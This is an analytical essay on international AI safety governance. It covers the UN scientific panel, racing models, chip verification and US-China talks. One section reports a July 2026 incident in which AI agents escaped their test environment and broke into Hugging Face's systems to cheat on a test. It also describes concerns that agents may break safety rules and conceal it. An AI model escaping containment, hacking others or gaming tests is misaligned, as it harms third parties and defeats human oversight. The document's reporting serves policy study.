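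China voted in favour and asked the panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, a core part of its work. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", Newsday reported. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, although the US government voted against the appointments.

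### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the panel's website, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report itself says that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

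According to the panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel says that without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set their own limits on how risky a model can be and still be released, and nobody outside verifies that they keep to those limits.

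The panel's figures also show that only a few governments would have to agree on a slowdown. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent.

The resolution restricts the panel to non-military subjects, so the panel does not assess autonomous weapons, the effect of AI on the balance of power, or the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where that touches on military matters. Its work therefore won't address the fear of a rival's military lead, which drives some governments to race. The restriction may have an advantage, since a report that ranked the great powers' military prospects would probably encourage a race. But an assessment that covers only the shared dangers leaves each side to estimate privately what it would lose by holding back.

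### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the panel got a real case to examine. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity exercise. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in order to cheat on the test. They stole no customer data. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion.

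The panel published its first thematic brief two months later, on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In the UN announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He and his colleagues had set out almost the same three conditions in February.

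The panel gives two possible explanations for the breach. The default explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. If the second explanation is right, stronger cybersecurity may not be enough, because future agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel concludes that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control more capable agents. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure at one company could spread across borders.

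The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. This position is reasonable given only one incident, which shows that the conditions can occur together but not how often they will or how much damage would follow. It also lets each government keep its prior view, because officials who doubt the danger can accept only the cybersecurity reading, while those who fear it can cite the loss-of-control reading.

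The two groups also define loss of control differently. In the brief, it means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Safety Report, it means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes for a few days before engineers shut it down could meet the brief's definition but not the Safety Report's. Negotiators who agreed to halt development after "a loss of control" would have to say which definition they meant.

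### Three assessments compared

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | Governments nominate them and an elected bureau chooses | Bengio leads an independent team; governments nominate advisers only | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers, with final responsibility resting on the chair | The panel's own members |
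| Speed | 7 years 5 months for the latest full cycle | About a year, with two updates in between | About three months for the first report and two for the first brief |
| Access to company secrets | None; it assesses published research | No right of access, though companies review drafts | No right of access, though some members work for companies |
| Use of AI in production | Human authors | Credits only people | Credits only people |
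| What a government commits to by accepting | In practice, not to dispute approved findings elsewhere; no duty to act | Nothing; nominating an adviser is not an endorsement | Nothing; voting for the members is not accepting their findings |

Both AI assessments meet two of the conditions for creating common knowledge, because they are public and everyone receives them at the same time. They lack joint endorsement by the rivals and a finding definite enough to act on. When the panel released its preliminary report, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the realities it described were now "impossible to set aside", according to the United Nations. But under the panel's disclaimer, the content does not represent the official position of any government. A government that dislikes the AI panel's findings does not need to do anything to resist them, whereas Saudi Arabia had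 to hold up a meeting in 2018 to resist the climate panel's findings.

The Safety Report and the UN panel overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel, and the panel cites the report as evidence.

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel has tested the main idea behind a shared assessment, that AI systems would do most of the analysis, but both show how much people can do on their own. The UN panel's two-month timeline for a brief would be fast enough to respond to an accident, though perhaps not to assess a training run before it starts.

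### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism of both groups is that they depend on what companies choose to make public, as the UN panel acknowledges. A good defence is that a rival can check published evidence. A report based on the confidential files of American companies would reveal a danger sooner, but Beijing would find it much harder to believe. This defence is weakest for the newest models, where a danger would probably appear first and outsiders know least. The Hugging Face breach came to light partly because the agents attacked another company, which reported it. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the panel might have had nothing to examine.

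Another complaint, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, some of which critics accuse of suppressing unwelcome research by their employees. These members know how companies build and test AI, and they are too few to outvote the other 36. They have also promised to take no instructions, though they still depend on their employers for a salary. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would help. Governments set those rules for the climate panel, but the UN resolution does not say who should set them for the AI panel. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on their procedures and publish them.

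In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the UN panel's definition of AI by comparing it with three earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI as systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN panel's definition includes neither and describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this draws attention to what the machine might do and away from the people who built it, which suits the industry.

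The panel discusses the makers elsewhere. It notes that private companies decide on training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. The brief on Hugging Face likewise blames training methods and neglected security, both human choices. So the definition probably affects the panel's findings less than Salvaggio fears. It could matter more if negotiators copied it into an agreement, because mutual restraint has to bind the people who train models.

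*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the related criticism that the first Safety Report concentrates on technical ways of reducing risk. The 2026 edition has a section on how societies can withstand and recover from harm, and another that covers competitive pressure on developers. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it does not consider whether developers should slow down.

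The last objection is to consensus wording. The UN panel says its report reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell whether the Chinese and American members agree on a particular sentence, which is what a rival government would most like to know. In the panel's defence, 40 people from such different countries could hardly have written a report in three months on any other terms, and the findings they kept are harder to dismiss as one country's view. The panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many members agree with each of its most important findings and what the others think.

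### Whether anyone has acted on them

Neither report has clearly led Washington or Beijing to change a policy. The American government moved away from both. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He spoke within weeks of the UN panel's report, but Chinese officials had already endorsed similar language at Bletchley, so the timing is weak evidence that the report influenced him.

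The breach seems to have had more effect than any assessment. 80,000 Hours lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". These responses began after OpenAI's disclosure in July, two months before the panel's brief.

There is better evidence that the reports have supplied a common vocabulary, particularly on the Chinese side. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes organising the renewed official talks between China and the United States around the Safety Report's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. For malfunctions, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests a regular joint working group on testing methods, incident reporting and release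 practices. The article also cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason to cooperate, because a model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain it.

Bengio and colleagues include state-linked attackers under malicious use, but Xiao's version narrows this to "misuse by nonstate actors". The narrower category is easier to discuss because neither government has to answer for its own hackers. The change also shows how two sides can use the same heading for different sets of risks.

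Chinese institutions have also relayed the UN panel's message. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the report as independent, scientific and non-political. Officials in Beijing almost certainly saw the warning, and American officials can see that Chinese state media carried it, but the coverage does not show that the Chinese government accepts the warning.

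On the American side, mostly researchers use the common vocabulary. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes a glossary in which Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, give parallel Chinese and American definitions of AI terms. They updated it in January 2026. Li finds no mechanism for bringing those definitions into the work of NIST, the US standards agency.

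### What scientists from both countries have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have come closer to a joint American and Chinese position than either report. They are private meetings of leading researchers, convened by the Safe AI Forum. Li counts five since October 2023, held at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants from both countries sign a joint statement, so it is clear who has endorsed what.

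In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines" that AI development should not cross, including autonomous self-replication and AI-enabled weapons development. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of the Safety Report's Tsinghua advisers, attended. Li also cites the Singapore Consensus of 2025, in which 88 people from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research.

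When nobody knows where the real danger begins, rivals could agree to use red lines instead. The Safety Report complements them by tracking how close models are to crossing one, the line against self-replication. In the tests it describes, models did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly on other steps needed to copy themselves. Rivals could turn this line into a list of such steps, with a warning when a model passes most of them and a halt when it passes all.

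The scientists have no power to order that halt, and Li argues that they are also far removed from the people who do. In Washington, philanthropists fund the dialogues, while the analysts who brief Congress mostly come from think tanks concerned with competition against China. Chinese researchers are closer to their government and have more influence over it, so Western colleagues wonder whether they are speaking for themselves. Li thinks the dialogues are worth protecting, and wants participants to brief officials directly and Chinese institutions to publish more of their methods.

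## From an accepted assessment to an actual halt

Two governments could accept the same assessment, each knowing that the other accepted it, without halting any training runs. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), Dario Amodei supports a pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* is a good guide to this stage because its two racing firms already know the hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster, at every level of the technology. Each firm advances until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. Advancing raises a firm's own profits and reduces its rival's. The danger lasts until both firms have stopped, and they then keep earning from what they have built.

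### When a developer stops

Let λ be the hazard rate and g the rate at which further work raises a developer's future profits while its rival stands still. Over a short time dt, continuing multiplies those profits by 1 + g·dt if no disaster happens, and the chance of no disaster is 1 − λ·dt. Continuing therefore multiplies expected future profits by about 1 + (g − λ)·dt, so the developer gains by continuing while g is above λ and stops once g has fallen to λ.

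Suppose the gain g is 0.20/(1 + t) a year after t years of work, whatever the rival has done. It is 20 percent a year at the start, 10 percent after one year and 5 percent after three. If both developers accept a hazard estimate of 0.05, they stop at year 3, and if they accept 0.10, they stop at year 1. Neither goes further, because each knows the other will see it stop and then have nothing to gain from continuing alone.

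If the true hazard is 0.10 but both developers believe it is 0.05, they race until year 3 and run a 26 percent chance of disaster. If they know the true hazard, they stop at year 1 and the chance falls to about 10 percent. They accept that remaining risk because both think the first year's gain is worth it.

Both developers have to accept the higher figure, because stopping alone at year 1 does not improve safety while the rival prolongs the danger until year 3.

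When developers compete for shares of one market, the gain also depends on how close the rival is. With one set of numbers from *Racing to Ruin*, a developer whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 periods, while two evenly matched developers may go on until about 3.5. Both know the hazard throughout, so rivalry causes the extra progress, and no assessor could prevent it.

All of this assumes that the danger ends when work stops. If models that already exist stay dangerous, stopping prevents only the danger that further work would add. Fudenberg and Koh show that developers then stop when g falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the rate at which they discount future profits. With the same g, an r of 0.05 and a hazard that rises by 0.01 a year, they stop after 1.25 years if the hazard starts at 0.05 and after 2.5 years if it starts at 0.10.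 The worse assessment doubles the length of the race because developers who expect a disaster anyway have less of a future to protect. An assessor should therefore report the danger from existing models separately from the danger that the next step would add.

### Seeing that the other side has stopped

Suppose each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.

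In a version with constant rates, slow detection alone keeps the race going when the average delay exceeds (λ − g + b)/(r·g), where b is the rate at which a rival's advances erode a firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh set λ at 1, g at 0.5, b at 0.25 and r at 0.1, which puts the limit at 15 periods. A disaster would arrive after one period on average, so detection would have to be implausibly slow to exceed that limit. With a hazard of 0.55, just above the gain, the limit drops to 6 periods, which is still long.

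Faster news rules out the endless race, but each firm would still rather stop second, since the last to stop ends up ahead. Both therefore hold out for a while, and their maximum expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay in news. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that if the leader and a close follower both add to the danger, the first firm to stop makes the race safer for the other, which may then run longer.

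### Doubting that it ever will

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each firm suspects its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. A government that signed the assessment without believing it would behave this way, and so would one that valued winning above survival.

With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is the reasonable type below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, reasonable firms may all stop at once or all race to the end, because each would join a joint stop but none would stop first. Above 17 percent, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival seems likely enough to hold out, so an endless race between two reasonable firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

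Those thresholds are low because a joint stop in the example is worth more than eight times as much as racing to the end. If the hazard is 0.55 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, the middle zone disappears and disaster is certain whenever trust is below 44 percent. This is a problem for a shared assessment, because a halt requires the most trust when the assessment first justifies one, with the danger only just above the gain.

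Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. The table uses the original numbers and assumes a firm that sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable.

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What reasonable firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 periods | Race until disaster |
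| Less than 0.56 periods | May stop together; an endless race becomes less likely as the delay shrinks |

A firm that has agreed to stop on a given day can cheat mildly by continuing until it sees its rival stop. If news of a halt travels slowly, waiting hurts the firm because the race and the danger continue in the meantime. With faster news, waiting does less harm, so both firms wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when news is faster still, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. Even with instant detection, two reasonable firms at this level of trust could still race to the end up to 30 percent of the time.

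### Knowing who is ahead

A shared assessment would probably also reveal something about how capable the leading models are, because an assessor can't say how close anyone is to a threshold without discussing their capabilities. Rivals could use this information to work out who is ahead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology. Each state decides how much of its capability to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. If the winner avoids disaster, the loser gets a share of the prize, which is smaller the more hostile the two states are.

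When each state knows only its own capability, the weakest cut the most corners because they assume they are behind. When capabilities are public, states take very large risks if they are close in capability and take more care if they are far apart. In the extreme case, where the slightest lead decides the race, if the loser gets a tenth of what the winner gets, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by 0.9. A gap of 0.09 means a 90 percent chance of disaster, a gap of 0.45 means 50 percent, and a gap of 0.9 or more means none.

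Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead matters. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is safer when a lead of 0.1 in performance wins less than about 65 percent of the time, and secrecy is safer when it wins more often. Ignorance of even one's own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge of it, because a state that can't tell whether it is behind has little reason to gamble.

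Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and when it discovered the mistake in 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the two countries were close, and Washington revived a satellite project it had been neglecting. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no regional race. These cases fit the theory, but there is only about one for each combination of conditions, which is too few to test it.

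American and Chinese developers are probably close enough for this to matter. An assessor could limit the harm by publishing the level of danger without ranking the developers, but inspectors who count chips will still learn a lot about who is ahead.

A known gap between rivals also affects what the laggard will sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a gentler bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when being first is worth a lot, whether it is depends on the size of the gap.

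### How people behaved in a race

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is a partial test of these ideas, because each player could see the other's progress, choices and accumulated risk. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a race that lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each time. A safe choice paid 1 unit, or 0.6 if the opponent chose unsafely. An unsafe choice paid 2.4 units, or 2 if the opponent also chose unsafely. The player who got further won 100 units, and tied players split them. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafely.

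Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by cheating a little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, a player who is also always safe ties and gets 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins by half a step and holds 110.4 units. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player has a 10 percent chance of losing them, so the average payoff is about 99 units. When the smallest lead wins the whole prize, a halt has to guard against small violations as well as large ones.

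Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, one about the level of risk and one about players' general attitude to risk, and neither held. The opponent's last move mattered more. When that move was unsafe, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so the player who was behind was more likely to choose unsafely. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance when first-round choices are left out. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the pattern slightly reverses. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for the effect only after their own predictions had failed. The result is still relevant because both sides in a halt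 have just chosen safety, and it suggests that the side behind would be more likely to end the halt.

### Agreed triggers and stops that are hard to undo

A trigger is a measurable event that the parties agree in advance will start a halt. Without one, they would have to negotiate after each new assessment over whether the danger was high enough to stop, while training continued.

Triggers also affect how much trust a halt requires. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a two-period delay, stopping on a common date requires 9 percent trust, while stopping first requires 17 percent. When the delay is shorter than about 1.1 periods, stopping first requires less trust than stopping together. So if inspectors would need months to confirm a halt, the parties should probably set a common date. If inspectors could confirm it within days, one side could stop a small part of its work, the other could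 match it, and they could continue in steps.

A halt needs a trigger that both sides can observe, which rules out "when the danger exceeds the gain" because neither side can see its rival's gain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on limiting the computation used in a training run, which inspectors could check by tracking chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists ways around such limits. A developer can fine-tune a model after a run that stayed under the limit, train it on a stronger model's outputs, enlarge it later, or use more computing power when running it. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same computation, so a fixed limit restricts them less every year.

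A better trigger might therefore combine a limit on computation with a test of what models can do. For instance, rivals could agree that all new training runs above a set size will stop within 14 days if any developer's model passes an agreed test of whether it can copy itself, or if the shared assessment puts the yearly chance of losing control above 5 percent. They would need to decide in advance who confirms that either condition has been met, since a developer whose model had just passed the test would want to dispute the result. They should also expect some developers to speed up as a trigger approaches, to enter the freeze with a lead.

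In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a milder measure for American law, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. A fixed wait is easier to accept than an open-ended halt, but a rival who does not wait gains an advantage of two or three months.

The halt also has to be hard to reverse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop for good, so each can rely on the other's stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if a firm can start again, the limit on how far the race goes no longer holds. Threats to resume could prolong a race, but they could also support an earlier stop if each side knew the other would restart in response to cheating.

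A pause in AI training is easy to undo because the chips are still there. Governments could make restarting harder by moving chips into monitored sites, cutting their power under observation, or halting the production of new ones. A permanent halt would be a mistake if the assessment turned out to be wrong. It may be enough for a restart to take longer than it takes to detect, so that a rival has time to respond.

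### Checking that the chips have stopped

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the parties would have to check that monitored sites keep to the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has enough hidden chips to break the agreement. The paper reviews eight proposals for international agreements and finds that most concentrate on the monitored sites.

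Governments could control those sites now if they were willing to let inspectors in. If less drastic measures don't give enough assurance, inspectors can cut the power and keep checking that it stays off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced production machines.

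Hidden chips are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips. Hiding just 1 percent of the 4.5 million untraced chips would take about four sites of that size. As training methods improve, smaller hidden sites will be enough to break an agreement.

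The table mostly follows Ansari, who rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026. The row on hidden sites draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether declared chips are present and off | Visits and cameras | Usable now | Needs access to every site |
| Whether a site is training a model | Power use and network traffic | Usable now as a rough signal, if owners cooperate | Decoys and false alarms |
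| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to servers in known places | Near term | Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Where new chips go | A registry that starts at the factory | Near term | Misses chips already sold |
| Whether a training run matched its description | Saved records and partial reruns | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computers that do the rerun |
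| How much computing a chip has done | A meter inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Whether outsiders can stop a chip | A switch that needs regular authorisation | Needs research | States may refuse to give others that power |
| Whether there are hidden sites | Satellites, sales records and informants | Works for large sites | Fails as sites get smaller |

Power monitoring can seem like a more reliable way to detect AI training than it is. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, when nobody was trying to fool it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the detectors were set to give a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary workloads. They labelled five kinds of non-training workload, including one built as a decoy, as training at least 97 percent of the time.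 Two of the three detection rules also missed about half the cases of one real kind of training. A government that relied on power readings could therefore wrongly accuse a rival of training AI, or fail to notice when a rival was doing so.

Inspectors can more easily check that every chip at a site is off than tell a forbidden training run from permitted work. But a total shutdown would end services that people and businesses use, so governments are more likely to accept a halt that leaves existing models running. One way to allow this is to let small groups of chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of 128 chips, which could answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would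 need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that inspectors' access could often replace the missing technology. That still looks right, though some of the research has since advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of computers without a processor that both sides trust, but it doesn't cover undeclared computers. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that only a small group of engineers is building such tools.

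Ansari cites an estimate that meters and similar devices inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. On that estimate, work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. A halt before then would have to rely mainly on people visiting buildings, which depends on whether governments let them in. Researchers from the US and China have begun to study that question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks at what past cooperation between the two governments suggests about checking AI commitments.

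The United States could also practise verification on its own export controls, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends. For example, an auditor might direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. This practice would show which methods work against people with a reason to cheat. But Beijing may not welcome these methods in a later treaty if they were first used to enforce restrictions on China.

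## Who would have to build, run and accept it

Assessors can examine secret models and inspectors can enter data centres only if the government in charge allows it. The governments that matter most by far are the United States and China, which have about 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). The two began official talks on AI risk during 2026.

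### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Earlier talks between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought political and foreign-policy officials. According to people familiar with the talks, cited by The Economist, the Chinese side would not discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on exports of advanced chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the mismatch between the delegations for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

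Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his promise depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to share best practices for keeping the models away from nonstate actors. Talks followed in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were not on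 the agenda. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive, but Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

Within a week, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which use different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter more in an assessment, where both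 governments would have to endorse the same sentence.

Two months later, the channel's details were still unsettled. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of an incident, a government can decide that an embarrassing event in one of its own laboratories was not serious enough to report. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) makes a useful comparison with disease. A government can report an outbreak without revealing its arsenal, and its neighbours want to know because the disease may reach them.

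Bessent's plans for November came closer to a shared assessment. In a speech on 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments that test models in the same way could at least compare their results, even if they disagreed about what the results meant.

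The two sides reported a narrower outcome after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency's account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. That account does not mention the military agreement, and neither account mentions testing models before release. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but a commitment that only one side has announced is not yet common knowledge.

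Other events that week made cooperation look less likely. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

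### What each government could offer and what it would refuse

The United States could offer the best evidence, because most leading developers are American and its testing agency, CAISI, already examines American and Chinese models. In return, it would learn how Chinese laboratories manage risks. American officials worry particularly about Chinese models because most are open, so anyone can download and alter them.

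Washington would almost certainly refuse to loosen its chip controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation. Even people who favour AI safety talks want to keep them separate from chip controls. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, since a country that adopts safety measures as a grudging concession will not carry them out well. Also, if Beijing endorsed a shared finding in return for chips, the American side could not tell whether Beijing believed it, and so could not rely on the endorsement.

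Washington would also refuse to hand over its strongest models. In June 2026 the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and it still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Amodei had already turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls such access "politically radioactive". A joint assessor would therefore have to use an older American model, an open model, or a strong model that stayed under American control.

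China's advantage is its legal power over its own developers. Sheehan describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that regulators first used to control what AI published online and have since extended to companion chatbots and AI agents. Beijing could probably order its companies to submit test results to an assessor more easily than Washington could. Joint assessment would also give Beijing a say in how others judge Chinese models, which American agencies now evaluate without consulting it.

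Chinese officials would resist any arrangement that seemed to keep China permanently in second place. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically stronger partner, and the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century have left officials cautious about deals that might slow the country down. Some also suspect that requests for safety data are a way to obtain Chinese technology. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

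China has also broken off technical talks over unrelated disputes. It ended climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A similar dispute could halt the work of an assessor that needed both governments' permission for every report, so the parties would do better to approve a year's schedule at once.

### What the developers say

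Developers hold most of the evidence, and their public positions changed considerably in 2026. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July was signed by employees and did not bind their employers. But OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have had loss-of-control incidents, later endorsed a warning about blind acceleration, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The Atlantic Council took the commitments seriously enough to ask several of its experts what they meant for China, in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

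Amodei's legislative plan of November is the most detailed. Besides the waiting period already described, it would make risk assessments compulsory, put outside evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training runs. All of these would help a shared assessor. The evaluators would produce evidence that did not come from the company's own staff, and the blocking power would let the government act on a finding. But the plan covers only American law, and Amodei still opposes a general pause.

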